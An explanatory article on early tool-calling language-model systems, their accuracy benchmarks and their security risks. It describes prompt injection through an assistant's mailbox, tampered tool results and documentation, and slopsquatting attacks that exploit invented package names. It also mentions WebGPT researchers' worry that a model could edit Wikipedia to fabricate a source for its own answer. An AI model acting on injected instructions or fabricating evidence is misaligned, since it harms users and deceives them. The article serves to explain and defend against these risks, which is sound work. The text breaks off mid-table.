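# Early language-model systems that call APIs, query databases and run workflows, and their security risks

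## What the early tool-using systems were

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. By itself, it cannot open a web page or send a message. Between 2021 and 2024, research groups and companies connected such models to other software, so that a line of model output could trigger a web search, a database query or an email. Today's AI agents descend from these systems and share their basic design. This design creates a security risk, because a program that acts on text may act on text from someone who should not control it.

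### Why developers gave models tools

In May 2022, the company AI21 Labs set out the motive for connecting language models to tools. Its paper *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022) listed four limits of the models of the day. They lacked current information, such as the day's exchange rate or even the date. They had no access to private information, such as the client list in a company's database. They were also weak at exact reasoning. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, added two-digit numbers without error but got only 80% of three-digit sums, 26% of four-digit sums and 9% of five-digit sums right. The last limit was cost. Further training on a single task (fine-tuning) made a model better at that task but worse at others, and nobody could afford to run a separate huge model for every task.

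Their solution was to leave arithmetic to a calculator and facts to a database, with a model in front to choose the right module. Leading models can now do sums of this size without a calculator. The first two limits remain, because training can't give a model tomorrow's prices or another company's private customer list. A recent textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), still gives timely and proprietary information as reasons for connecting models to outside sources.

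All four limits concern getting answers right, and a model that could look things up and calculate would overcome most of them without changing anything in the world. The other ambition, for models to make such changes, appeared in the same month. In *TALM*, three Google researchers, Parisi, Zhao and Fiedel (2022), wrote that many useful tasks would benefit from access to programs that "read or modify state".

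### The parts of a tool-using system

A hypothetical but ordinary example is an office assistant that can read a company mailbox, query a customer database and send email. An employee asks it to find out whether the customer who wrote that morning has an unpaid invoice, and to reply.

The model receives this request as part of its *context*, the text it sees when it produces its next output. The context also holds the developer's instructions and a description of each *tool*, meaning any program outside the model that the model can call. Every tool has an *API* (application programming interface), the fixed set of requests it accepts from other programs. The model writes a *tool call*, a piece of output that names a tool and gives its arguments, in this case the mailbox tool and this morning's date. The call is only text until the *runtime*, the ordinary software around the model, executes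 it and inserts the result into the context as more text, called an *observation*. The model reads the customer's email there, then writes a second call to the database and a third that sends the reply. A model and runtime that repeat this cycle until the task is finished make up an *agent*. Van Duijn and colleagues call the runtime a "harness" and define an agentic model as a language model plus a harness.

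The mail server and the database accept a request only with a *credential* (a password, API key or access token that proves the request is authorised). The runtime can attach the credential to each call without including it in the model's input. This protects the credential itself but does not stop anyone who can influence the model's output from using the access it grants.

A *side effect* is a change that a tool call makes in the world, such as a sent email or a deleted record. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, have a compact notation for tool calls in which the idea is easy to see:

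Exec(*d*, *u*; *s*) → (*f*, *s′*)

The runtime executes tool *d* with arguments *u* while the environment is in state *s*. The call returns feedback *f* to the model and leaves the environment in state *s′*. If *s′* equals *s*, the tool only read something. If they differ, the call had a side effect. The office assistant only reads when it searches the mailbox or looks up an invoice, but it has a side effect when it sends the reply. A mistaken look-up leads to a wrong answer and another try, whereas sending an email can't be undone.

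In practice, tools that act on the world are hard to distinguish from tools that don't. *Augmented Language Models* (Mialon, Dessì and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model calls both in the same way. For example, it can write Python code to solve an equation or to move a robot arm. A runtime therefore cannot judge the danger of a call from the form of the output, because the danger depends on what the tool does. The paper also classes controlling a search engine as acting on the world. A search query does send text to an outside company, and that text may be confidential.

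### From a text browser to a common standard

OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, December 2021) was an early case of a large model operating a live service step by step. It gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser. At each step the model received a written summary that included the question and the current page, and had to reply with one command from a short list: search Bing, follow a link, find a phrase, scroll, go back, quote a passage or stop. The runtime ignored anything else. The model learned the commands from about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser. A second model, trained on about 16,000 human comparisons of answers, then picked the best of up to 64 attempts. Human judges preferred the best version's answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time.

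Nakano and colleagues also considered what harm the browser might allow. They wrote that a model with access to web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer, and that training would probably reinforce this behavior. They judged the actual risk very low because the model could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links. This argument is sound for a model that misbehaves unprompted, since the runtime enforces the restriction whatever the model writes. It does not cover web pages written to mislead the model. WebGPT did sometimes quote highly unreliable sources, but it could only pass on their errors in its answers because it could not take other actions.

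TALM made the exchange between model and tool more general. Parisi and colleagues trained fairly small models to write a tool's name and input, followed by a marker. When the marker appeared, the runtime called the tool and appended the result, and the model then wrote the answer. In their weather example, the model is asked about the heat in New York, looks up the city's forecast and reports the high of 20°C. Training needed few worked examples, 150 for general-knowledge questions. The model then attempted a larger set of questions with known answers, sampling up to 600 sequences of tool input, result and answer for each. Sequences that ended in the right answer went into the next round of training. On Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, a TALM with 220 million parameters beat a 3-billion-parameter model without tools.

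The tools in those experiments were a text index, a search engine and a formula solver, so 600 attempts affected nobody. With the state-changing APIs that the paper anticipates, the same procedure could send or book something hundreds of times per exercise. Its filter would not catch this because it checks only the final answer.

The largest plan, *TaskMatrix.AI* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), came from Microsoft in March 2023. It proposed a shared platform of millions of APIs, which developers would register, update and delete themselves. The model outlines the task, a selector searches the platform for suitable APIs, the model writes code that calls them, and an executor runs the code. The applications include image editing, office software, cloud services, robots and household devices. The design calls for a check that the code or its outcome satisfies the user's instruction, but this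 does little to establish whether the actions are permitted.

In the proposal, each API comes with documentation for the model to read. The example entry describes a function that opens a file. The argument "r", the default, opens it for reading, and "w" opens it for writing. In Python, which the example is modelled on, "w" also erases the file's existing contents, so a single letter of the model's output determines whether the file is read or erased.

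In the same month, OpenAI brought tool use to the public with ChatGPT plugins. A plugin is a third-party tool that a developer adds to a chatbot by publishing a description of its API. *Tool Learning with Foundation Models* (Qin, Hu and colleagues, 2023) mentions an early demonstration in which GPT-4 wrote a to-do-list plugin for ChatGPT. *Tool Learning with Large Language Models* (Qu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reports that even simple queries with plugins could take five seconds. The important change for security was that outsiders now supplied the tools. The makers of WebGPT and TALM had chosen every tool themselves, but plugin developers wrote both the program and the description that went into the model's context.

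The table gives the main systems by date of first publication or launch.

| Date | System | What it could touch | Could it change anything outside itself? | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2021 | WebGPT | Bing search, existing web links | No | Nakano and colleagues |
| May 2022 | MRKL | Calculator, currency converter, database API | Not in the uses described, which look up or calculate | Karpas and colleagues |
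| May 2022 | TALM | Text index, search engine, formula solver | No, though its makers aimed at this | Parisi and colleagues |
| Oct 2022 | ReAct | Wikipedia search and look-up | No, in this set-up | Mialon and colleagues |
| Oct 2022 | LangChain | APIs, databases and other systems that a developer connects | Yes, if a connected tool can | Qu and colleagues |
| Feb 2023 | Toolformer | Calculator, question answering, search, translation, calendar | No | van Duijn and colleagues |
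| Mar 2023 | ChatGPT plugins | Third-party web services | Yes, depending on the plugin | Qu and colleagues |
| Mar 2023 | HuggingGPT | Other AI models | No, it combined their outputs | Xu and colleagues |
| Mar 2023 | TaskMatrix.AI | Office software, cloud services, robots, home devices | Yes, by design | Liang and colleagues |
| Mar 2023 | Auto-GPT | The internet and APIs, with minimal human input | Yes | Qu and colleagues |
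| May 2023 | Gorilla | API calls, which it wrote as text | Only if other software ran the calls | van Duijn and colleagues |
| Jun 2023 | OpenAI function calling | Functions that a developer defines | Yes, if a function can | van Duijn and colleagues |
| Jul 2023 | ToolLLM | 16,464 public web APIs | Depends on the API | Qu and colleagues |
| Nov 2024 | Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's open standard for connecting models to tools and data | Files, databases, search engines and other services | Yes, depending on the tool | van Duijn and colleagues |

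Until early 2023, the research prototypes in this list mostly read information and did calculations. The exception was LangChain, a kit that let developers connect a model to whatever they liked. Over a few weeks in the spring of 2023, systems that could also make changes outside the model reached a wide public.

### What the surveys said about security

Surveys from this period barely discussed attackers. In February 2023, Mialon and colleagues classified systems by whether they reason in steps, whether they use tools or act, and whether their behaviour comes from fixed rules or training. Their only paragraph on harm doesn't mention attackers. They warn there that answers from tools may seem more authoritative than they are, and that letting tools act without human approval widens the range of possible damage.

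Two months later Qin and colleagues classified tools by their interface: physical devices, graphical screens and program code. They considered an attacker who tampers with a tool or its manual, for instance by making a news API return biased reports. They criticized most defensive research for covering only the model, and they asked which tools a model should have at all. Calculators and translators seemed safe to them, but they thought internet access and real-world decisions might be dangerous. They predicted these risks without testing them experimentally, but they identified a weak point that plugins had just opened to outsiders.

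In *Nervous About ChatGPT?* (August 2023), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders warned about Microsoft's plan for millions of APIs, which they compared to "letting a toddler loose in a weapons depot". They ranked tools by risk. Tools that look up information, calculate or read sensors carry a little risk, while those that send messages to third parties or operate locks and machines carry much more. Combining the two groups makes each more dangerous. In their example, a model finds someone's phone number, records the person's voice, impersonates them to their bank and empties the account, using a simple tool at each step. They conceded that nobody yet knew whether models could carry out such a sequence, but their ranking holds either way because it depends on what the tools permit.

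Qu and colleagues (2024) divided tool use into four stages: planning the task, selecting a tool, calling it and writing the response. Their discussion of seven open problems includes one paragraph on safety. They also warn that attackers could manipulate tool results to cause harmful responses, but by harm they mean a bad answer there, even though their survey covers tools that shop and schedule. Researchers had only just begun to measure safety. Of the 33 benchmarks in the survey, three are labelled "safety", and the oldest of these dates from September 2023. One of the three, *ToolSword* (2024), criticizes earlier work on tool use for overlooking new safety concerns. One such concern is that a model that refuses an unsafe request in conversation may fulfil it through a tool.

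By 2026, Xu and colleagues give the subject a full chapter. They treat attacks through a single tool as well documented and focus on workflows that combine many tools. They note that parallel reads are fairly safe, but simultaneous writes can conflict and leave records inconsistent. In long sequences, malicious text in one early result can affect every later step that reuses it. They consider harmful actions the main threat, whereas the earlier surveys mostly concerned harmful text.

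Schneier and Sanders's warning about combinations applies directly to the office assistant. Its mailbox tool brings in text from anyone who knows the address, its database tool has access to private records, and its email tool can send those records anywhere. Each tool is reasonable alone, but together they give an outsider a possible route to the customer list through prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user.

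Such agents are part of ordinary work in 2026. Xu and colleagues review their use in software engineering, company workflows, graphical interfaces and mobile systems. Van Duijn and colleagues describe assistants for shopping, flight operations, medicine and trading.

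## How a model's text becomes an API call

Every action the office assistant takes, useful or harmful, begins as a line of text that the runtime treats as a request. The model may name the wrong tool, name one that doesn't exist, or give the right tool the wrong arguments. The early projects measured how often these errors occur, and an attacker can exploit at least one of them.

### One call from start to finish

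Suppose the assistant has read the customer's email and needs the invoice. Its context includes a description of a database tool, `find_invoices`, which takes a customer number and a payment status. The model produces text as a series of tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To call the tool, it produces the tokens that spell the tool's name and arguments, here customer 4417 and the status "unpaid", then a token that marks the end of the call.

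The runtime stops the model at that mark, because otherwise the next tokens would be a guess at the result. It then parses the text into a tool name and labelled arguments, sends the arguments to the program with that name, and adds the returned invoice record to the context as an observation.

The runtime can check whether the call parses and the tool exists, but not whether 4417 is the customer who wrote that morning. The model predicted that number as it predicts any other text, and the database returns data for whichever customer number it receives.

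### Getting arguments out of a sentence

In the MRKL design, a small neural network called the router chooses a module for each request. A module can be another language model or an ordinary program such as a calculator. If no module fits, the router sends the request to the general language model. Developers who add a module have to retrain only the router.

Passing a request to another language model is easy because both sides work with plain text. But a calculator needs two numbers and an operation, which the router has to extract from a sentence such as "I dropped one ball". Karpas and colleagues tested this step with a model of 7 billion parameters. They left the model unchanged and trained a ten-token prefix placed before each question. In the first test, the training questions used only 40 pairs of one-digit numbers, while the test questions used numbers of up to nine digits. The calculator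 did all the arithmetic, so every wrong answer came from the model passing on the wrong numbers or operation.

Accuracy was 100% for addition at every length and for multiplication at every length except six digits, where it was 98%. GPT-3 on its own got only about a quarter of four-digit sums right. The design's whole advantage is that copying long numbers into a calculator is much easier than adding them.

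Despite these figures, the skill did not always transfer to new kinds of questions. A model trained on digits got only 15.6% of questions right when the numbers were written as words, as in "twenty seven plus thirteen", though one trained on words got 98.7% right with digits. Models trained on single operations could handle a string of additions and subtractions, but they got about 1% right when asked to add one number to the product of two others.

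Karpas and colleagues concluded that developers must train and test the extraction of arguments separately for each tool. They also saw an advantage in the system being able to cite the calculator as the reason for its answer. That reason holds only if the extracted arguments are correct, because a calculator given the wrong arguments returns an exact answer to the wrong sum.

### Learning when to call

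Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, did without a router. They trained one model, the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-J, to write calls in the middle of ordinary text. It had five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search, a translator and a question-answering system. A call consists of the tool's name and its input, and the result follows an arrow:

`400 (or [Calculator(400 / 1400) → 0.29] 29%) passed`

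The model writes everything up to the arrow, and the runtime adds the result and the closing bracket.

The training data came from ordinary web pages, which contain no such calls. Schick and colleagues gave the untrained model a few written examples for each tool and had it propose calls. For each position in a text, they computed the probability that the model would open a call there. They kept the likeliest positions, sampled several calls at each one and executed them all. They then had to decide which calls were worth learning from, and for this they used the model's own prediction error, or loss:

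*L*(*z*) = − Σⱼ *w*ⱼ₋ᵢ · log *p*(*x*ⱼ | *z*, *x*₁ … *x*ⱼ₋₁), summed from *j* = *i* to *n*

Here *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the tokens of the original page, and *i* is the position of the proposed call. The model gives probability *p* to the actual next token, given the earlier tokens and some extra text *z* placed in front of them. A low loss means the model predicted the page well. The weights *w* add up to one and fall to zero after five tokens, so only the tokens right after the call affect the loss.

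The filter compares two versions of this loss. *L*⁺ is the loss when *z* contains the call and its result. *L*⁻ is the smaller of two losses, one with no call at all and one with the call but no result. The second is there because a question can give away part of its answer. The call stays in the training data if

*L*⁻ − *L*⁺ ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold that the developers choose. At τ = 1, the result has to make the next few tokens about 2.7 times as probable, on a weighted (geometric) average.

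In an example with invented losses, the sentence "A crate holds 24 bottles, so 15 crates hold 360 bottles" has two proposed calls just before "360".

| Proposed call | Loss with no call | Loss with call, no result | Loss with call and result (*L*⁺) | *L*⁻ − *L*⁺ | Kept at τ = 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator(15 * 24) → 360 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 2.4 − 0.5 = 1.9 | Yes |
| Calculator(24 / 15) → 1.6 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.5 − 2.7 = −0.2 | No |

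One real call, a question about the length of the Nile, scored 2.08. Another, a search prompted by the line "Catch this fast train to success!", found an article about a pop song but still scored 0.92, above the threshold of τ = 0.5. Schick and colleagues thought a little of this noise might help by teaching the model not to follow every result blindly.

The method suits tools that look things up. It keeps calls whose results help predict the next words on a page, whether or not those results are true. A tool that sends email returns little more than a confirmation, which does almost nothing to help predict the text, so the filter would discard nearly all such calls. But the calls run before they are filtered, as in TALM's training procedure, so the emails would already have been sent.

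The number of examples varied widely among the five tools. At τ = 1, the filter kept 60,974 examples of Wikipedia searches, 20,587 of calendar calls and 18,526 of question-answering calls, but only 1,034 of translations and 994 of calculations. It took more than a million documents to get a few thousand useful calculator calls.

Toolformer still beat GPT-3, a model some 25 times larger, on three sets of arithmetic word problems, scoring 40.4%, 29.4% and 44.0% against 14.0%, 10.0% and 19.8%. It also did better at completing factual statements, scoring 53.5% against 39.8% on the set with the widest gap. GPT-3 did better on general-knowledge questions where Toolformer relied on its search engine (65.9% against 48.8% on one set). In tests with smaller models, those below about 775 million parameters gained little from most of the tools.

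How often the model called a tool depended heavily on a runtime setting. Under the usual rule, which always picks the most likely token, the model made a call for 40.3% of the factual statements. When Schick and colleagues set the runtime to start a call whenever the token that opens one was among the ten most likely, the share rose to 98.1%. On a set of web questions, it rose from 8.5% to 100%. A developer can therefore make a model much more likely to call tools without retraining it.

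Toolformer also allowed only one call per input, so that the model couldn't get stuck calling tools. This ruled out any task that needs two calls, such as getting today's date and then asking which team a footballer plays for now. The training data had no examples of one call building on another either, because each call was sampled independently.

### Calls to tools that don't exist

Five tools are few enough to cover in training. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023) worked with a much larger set in *Gorilla*. Their benchmark, APIBench, contains 1,645 API calls that load machine-learning models from the public collections TorchHub, TensorFlow Hub and HuggingFace. GPT-4 wrote ten requests for each call, and the model under test had to answer a request with the right line of Python.

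The benchmark checks the structure of the code because running it wouldn't show whether an answer is right, since more than 40 of the models can classify an image. A parser turns the line of code into a syntax tree, with the function at the root and the arguments as branches, and a program searches the database for a call that contains this tree. The program compares the arguments that identify the tool, such as the repository and the model name, and ignores optional ones. If the tree matches a call in the database but not the one requested, the answer is an error. If it matches nothing in the database, the language model has invented the call.

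| Model | Collection | Correct | Real but wrong | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | TorchHub | 38.70% | 24.7% | 36.55% |
| Gorilla | TorchHub | 59.13% | 33.87% | 6.98% |
| GPT-4 with retrieved documentation | TorchHub | 59.13% | 39.78% | 1.07% |
| GPT-4 | TensorFlow Hub | 18.20% | 3.13% | 78.65% |
| Gorilla | TensorFlow Hub | 83.79% | 10.80% | 5.40% |

Patil and colleagues trained Gorilla, a 7-billion-parameter model, on requests and calls from these same collections, which gave it an advantage over GPT-4. The database also left out TensorFlow Hub models with poor documentation, so a call to one of those would count as invented even though the model exists. Both points favor Gorilla, but they hardly explain a gap of 73 percentage points.

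On TorchHub, Gorilla invented fewer calls, but a third of its calls named a real model that was the wrong one. Giving GPT-4 documentation almost eliminated its invented calls, but the share that named the wrong model rose from 24.7% to 39.78%. This matters for safety because a call to the wrong tool runs, whereas a call to a missing tool normally fails with an error message.

The documentation came from a retriever, a search program that finds the entry closest to the user's request and adds it to the context. ToolLLM also used one. A poorly matched entry can be worse than no entry. On TensorFlow Hub, the accuracy of a version of Gorilla trained without documentation fell from 83.79% with no entry to 34.30% when a simple word-matching retriever supplied one. Training with documentation made the model follow the entry more closely, so if someone changed the entry to point to another repository,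 the model's call changed too. This keeps calls up to date, but it also lets whoever edits the documentation influence what the model calls.

### What a schema check catches

In June 2023, OpenAI made tool calls a standard feature of its commercial models. *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) introduced versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 trained to recognise when a request needs a function and to reply with the function's arguments in JSON, a common text format for labelled data. The developer describes each function in a schema that lists its arguments and their types. The runtime can check a call against the schema before executing it.

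For the office assistant, the schema of `find_invoices` might require a whole number for the customer and either "paid" or "unpaid" for the status.

| Call from the model | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| get_invoice_list(customer: 4417) | Rejected, no such function |
| find_invoices(customer: "Jansen", status: "unpaid") | Rejected, the customer must be a number |
| find_invoices(customer: 4417, status: "overdue") | Rejected, not an allowed status |
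| find_invoices(customer: 4471, status: "unpaid") | Accepted, but two digits are swapped and the invoice belongs to someone else |

A check is only as strict as the types the developer chooses. One of OpenAI's example functions returns the top customers by revenue and takes a start date, an end date and a limit, so the worst a bad call can do is fetch the wrong list. Another, `sql_query(query: string)`, accepts any text as a database query, so a query that deletes records passes the check. The example for sending email has the same weakness, because the recipient can be any string. OpenAI advised developers to ask the user for confirmation before an action with real-world impact, such as sending an email or making a purchase.

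Early systems often made well-formed calls with the wrong contents. In *TOOLVERIFIER*, Mekala, Weston and colleagues (2024) gave models 420 requests and a choice of 17 real tools for weather, travel, housing and cat pictures. A call counted as successful only if it returned exactly the same response as the reference call. NexusRaven-V2, a model built for function calling, chose the right tool 93.81% of the time but made a successful call only 50.71% of the time. For travel booking, the figures were 93.33% and 27.5%. Testing only the choice of tool would have missed most of these failures.

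Models can also confuse tools with similar descriptions. In one example from the training data, CarLocator lists dealers by price range and CarFinder lists them by car model and distance. Someone who wants a particular Audi within ten miles needs CarFinder, though both names fit the request. Mekala and colleagues had their model produce its two best candidates, write a question to distinguish them, and answer it before choosing. They did the same for each argument. These checks raised the rate of successful calls from 81.43% to 89.52% but required several extra model outputs per call.

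### How an attacker can register an invented name

A model that invents a function does little harm when the developer has fixed the list of functions, because the runtime rejects any name outside it. The risk is greater when strangers can add to the list, as they can with software packages, the ready-made components that programmers install with one command. Python packages come from a public registry called PyPI and JavaScript packages from one called npm. Anyone with an email address can upload to either, and neither reviews first-time uploads.

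In an attack that security researchers call slopsquatting, the attacker asks a model for code on many topics and notes which packages in the answers don't exist. The attacker then uploads a malicious package under one of those names. Later, the model suggests the same name to a programmer, who installs the package, and the attacker's code runs on the programmer's machine. The attacker never has to contact the victim or tamper with the model.

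Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how many invented package names such an attacker could exploit. They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open-source models did not exist. The models invented 205,474 different names in all. The attack also depends on models repeating the invented names, and 43% of the names recurred across repeated queries, according to Slashdot's *AI-Generated Code Creates Major Security Risk Through 'Package Hallucinations'* (2025). Spracklen and colleagues point out that looking a name up in the registry before installing it doesn't protect users, because the package exists once the attacker has uploaded it. They also describe an earlier experiment in which a researcher published a package under an invented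 name, and people downloaded it and built it into other software.

Newer models still invent package names. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) ran the same prompts in April 2026 on five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of their package mentions were invented, about the same rate as commercial models in 2024. DeepSeek's open model did no worse than the others. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so a malicious package uploaded under one of those names could reach users of several companies' products. Churilov estimates that a search on this scale costs about $1,160.

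Attackers seem to have made little use of this so far. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 had been registered about six months later, and at least one of those packages carried malware. Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for that whole period, but the names on it were registered no more often than the rest. That comparison was too small to detect anything but a large effect. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had once belonged to malicious packages since removed from the registries.

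*Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports worse results for models that programmers run on their own computers. Its classifier flagged 179 of 823 package suggestions. About half of the flagged names were already on PyPI, but the classifier flagged existing packages for suspicious metadata, which doesn't mean that attackers had registered them all. A single name, "pil", a lookalike of the image library Pillow, accounted for 36 of the flags. Some Python packages have one name in code and another in the install command, and Churilov's rates fell by about a fifth after a correction for this and similar miscounts. A programmer who confuses the two names can still install a package that a stranger has uploaded under the wrong one.

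Both studies counted package names in generated code, so a person still had to run the install command. An agent that installs packages by itself removes the person's last chance to notice a strange name. A company can restore a fixed list by allowing its agents to install only packages it has approved.

### How accurate tool calls are in 2026

Leading models now mostly get single calls right. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) extended the syntax-tree method from APIBench to thousands of functions in several programming languages, and also tested whether models refrain from calling when no function fits. The best models excelled at calls within a single turn but were weaker when they had to remember earlier information or make decisions over a long task. Xu and colleagues still list wrong arguments among the usual causes of failure when agents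 combine several tools.

Recent benchmarks therefore score whole tasks. MCP Atlas has 1,000 tasks that use tools from 36 real MCP servers. In June 2026, CodingFleet's *MCP Atlas Leaderboard* listed 83.6% for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and 83.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Each company ran its own test set-up, so the small difference is not meaningful. On Toolathlon, another tool-use benchmark, Claude Fable 5 completed 61.7% of tasks at the first attempt and took 19.8 turns on average, according to the website Agentpedia. If a single mistake ruined a task and every turn were equally reliable, that score would correspond to about 97.6% accuracy per turn.

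## How calls are chained into workflows

The office assistant's three calls have to run in order because each needs the result of the one before. Early systems left the order to the model. Some had it choose one call at a time, while others had it write a complete plan first or try several sequences until one worked. The method affects how often tasks succeed and how much a tool's result can change what happens next.

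### One step at a time

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, had the model choose each call after seeing the result of the previous one. At step *t*, the model's context is

*c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ)

where each *o* is an observation and each *a* an action. The model chooses its next action with probability π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ), so anything in the context can influence the choice.

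Earlier agents had to choose each action from a fixed set *A* of possible calls. Yao and colleagues widened the set to *Â* = *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* contains every possible piece of text. They call an action from *L* a thought. A thought changes nothing outside the model and returns no observation, but the runtime adds it to the context, where it can guide later calls.

They tested this with PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. They put a few handwritten examples in its context and didn't train it further. For factual questions, the model could take three actions. "Search" returns the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, "lookup" returns the next sentence on that page containing a given phrase, and "finish" submits the answer. One of the examples is a question about the Colorado orogeny, an ancient episode of mountain building. The question is how high the land is in the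 area that the orogeny's eastern sector extends into.

| Thought (paraphrased) | Action | Observation (shortened) |
|---|---|---|
| Find the area first, then its elevation | Search[Colorado orogeny] | An episode of mountain building in Colorado |
| The text doesn't mention the eastern sector, so look for it | Lookup[eastern sector] | It extends into the High Plains |
| Find the elevation of the High Plains | Search[High Plains] | The name refers to one of two regions |
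| The one in the United States is needed | Search[High Plains (United States)] | The land rises from about 1,800 to 7,000 feet |
| That is the answer | Finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft] | None |

The third call turns up an ambiguity that a plan written in advance would probably have missed, and the next thought resolves it.

ReAct had mixed results on factual questions. On HotpotQA, where each question draws on at least two Wikipedia passages, it answered 27.4% correctly, compared with 29.4% for the same model reasoning step by step without tools. On FEVER, where the model judges whether Wikipedia supports a claim, ReAct scored 60.9% and the model without tools scored 56.3%. Without the thoughts, ReAct's scores fell to 25.7% on HotpotQA and 58.9% on FEVER.

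Yao and colleagues then read 50 failures of each method on HotpotQA to see what had gone wrong.

| Cause of failure | ReAct | Reasoning alone |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning, including endless repetition | 47% | 16% |
| Search returned nothing useful | 23% | Not applicable |
| Invented facts | 0% | 56% |
| Correct answer in different words from the answer key | 29% | 28% |

Access to Wikipedia stopped the model from inventing facts, but it also introduced new ways to fail. In one common failure, the model got stuck repeating the same thoughts and calls, so the runtime stopped it after seven steps on HotpotQA and five on FEVER. The best version on HotpotQA then fell back on a majority vote among 21 attempts to reason without tools, which raised the score to 35.1%.

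ReAct helped more in tasks that required many actions. In ALFWorld, a text game set in a household, a task such as examining a paper under a desk lamp can take more than 50 steps. In WebShop, a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products, the model has to buy one that fits a description. ReAct succeeded in 71% of the ALFWorld games and 40% of the WebShop purchases, compared with 37% and 29.1% for systems trained on large numbers of examples. Without the thoughts, PaLM-540B reached 45% on ALFWorld and 30.1% on WebShop, so the thoughts account for only part of the ALFWorld gain. The 71% comes from the best of six sets of examples, and the average was 57%.

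Yao and colleagues kept the model from making real purchases or editing Wikipedia because they thought an agent with wider access might look up private information or take harmful actions. They also found that a person could turn a failing ALFWorld game into a success by deleting one false sentence from the model's thoughts and adding a few hints to another, which they saw as a convenient way to correct an agent. But it also means that a few words from anyone, once in the context, can redirect everything the agent does afterwards.

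It is less clear why ReAct works. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati repeated the ALFWorld test with four other models and altered the examples. One version put all the thoughts before the first action. Another replaced the thoughts with a stock phrase that contained no information about the task.

| Model | Original ReAct | Thoughts moved to the start | Thoughts replaced by a stock phrase |
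|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6% | 46.6% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.7% | 61.9% | 41% |
| GPT-4 | 23.3% | 43.3% | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus | 56.6% | 50% | 30% |

Verma and colleagues attribute ReAct's success to the close resemblance between the examples and the task, not to the position or content of the thoughts. Success fell sharply when the examples showed a different kind of task, even within the same household. For instance, a model shown how to put one object somewhere had trouble putting two objects there.

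This conclusion fits the three OpenAI models better than Claude Opus, whose success rate fell by almost half without meaningful thoughts. Every version also alternated calls and observations, so the critique doesn't apply to that part of the design. For developers of that period, the findings meant that an agent that could handle one workflow might fail at a very similar one. Training was one way to reduce the dependence on examples. When Yao and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter version of PaLM on 3,000 successful traces, it did better on HotpotQA than the 62-billion-parameter version did with any set of examples.

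### A plan before the first call

*HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) has ChatGPT plan the whole workflow in advance. Its tools are AI models from Hugging Face, including models that recognise objects, generate images and process speech. ChatGPT first turns the request into a list of tasks, then selects a model for each one. The system then runs the models, and ChatGPT writes the answer from their results.

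Each task in the list has a name, a number (`id`), the numbers of any tasks it depends on (`dep`), and its arguments (`args`). One example request asks for a picture of a girl reading a book, based on an existing image called e3.jpg. The plan has two tasks:

| id | Task | dep | args |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Detect the pose | −1 (none) | image: e3.jpg |
| 1 | Generate an image from a pose and a text | 0 | text: "a girl reading a book"; image: the output of task 0 |

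The output of task 0 doesn't exist yet when ChatGPT writes the plan, so ChatGPT puts a placeholder with that task's number in the arguments of task 1. The runtime runs task 0, replaces the placeholder with the result and starts task 1. Tasks that don't depend on each other can run at the same time.

The office assistant could use the same kind of plan, taking the arguments of the invoice query from the email and the contents of the reply from the invoice. This would limit what a misleading email could do, because none of the four stages adds tasks once results come in. But the email could still affect the arguments. If the plan takes the recipient's address from the email, the sender decides where the reply goes. A fixed plan also handles unexpected results poorly. If the customer writes from an unknown address, the query finds nothing, whereas a ReAct agent could try again with the customer's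 name.

Hugging Face has too many models for ChatGPT to read every description, so the runtime selects models of the right type and gives ChatGPT a shortlist of the most downloaded. Shen and colleagues reasoned that downloads reflect quality to some extent. But a popular model isn't necessarily safe, and a publisher might inflate the count with automated downloads.

### Going back after a failed attempt

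A ReAct agent follows a single path, so one bad call can lead to more bad calls. *ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023) lets the model abandon a path and try another. The researchers collected 53,190 APIs from RapidAPI, a marketplace where developers offer web services, and kept 16,464 after removing unreliable ones. These APIs served purposes such as weather, shopping and social media. ChatGPT wrote requests that called for one or more of these APIs and then searched for a sequence of calls that would fulfil each request. The finished dataset contains 469,585 real API calls.

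The search forms a tree in which each branch is a different sequence of calls. After each result, the model can make another call, give a final answer or call a special function named "Finish by Giving Up". If it gives up, the runtime returns to an earlier point in the tree and prompts the model for a call that differs from those already tried. The search is depth-first, so it follows one branch to its end before starting another. Because one successful branch is enough, this usually takes less computation than extending all the branches together.

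Qin and colleagues compared the search with ReAct, using ChatGPT for both. Because the search calls the model more often, they also repeated ReAct until it had cost the same amount. The table shows the share of requests each method completed.

| Method | One tool | Several tools from one category | Several tools from one themed collection | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
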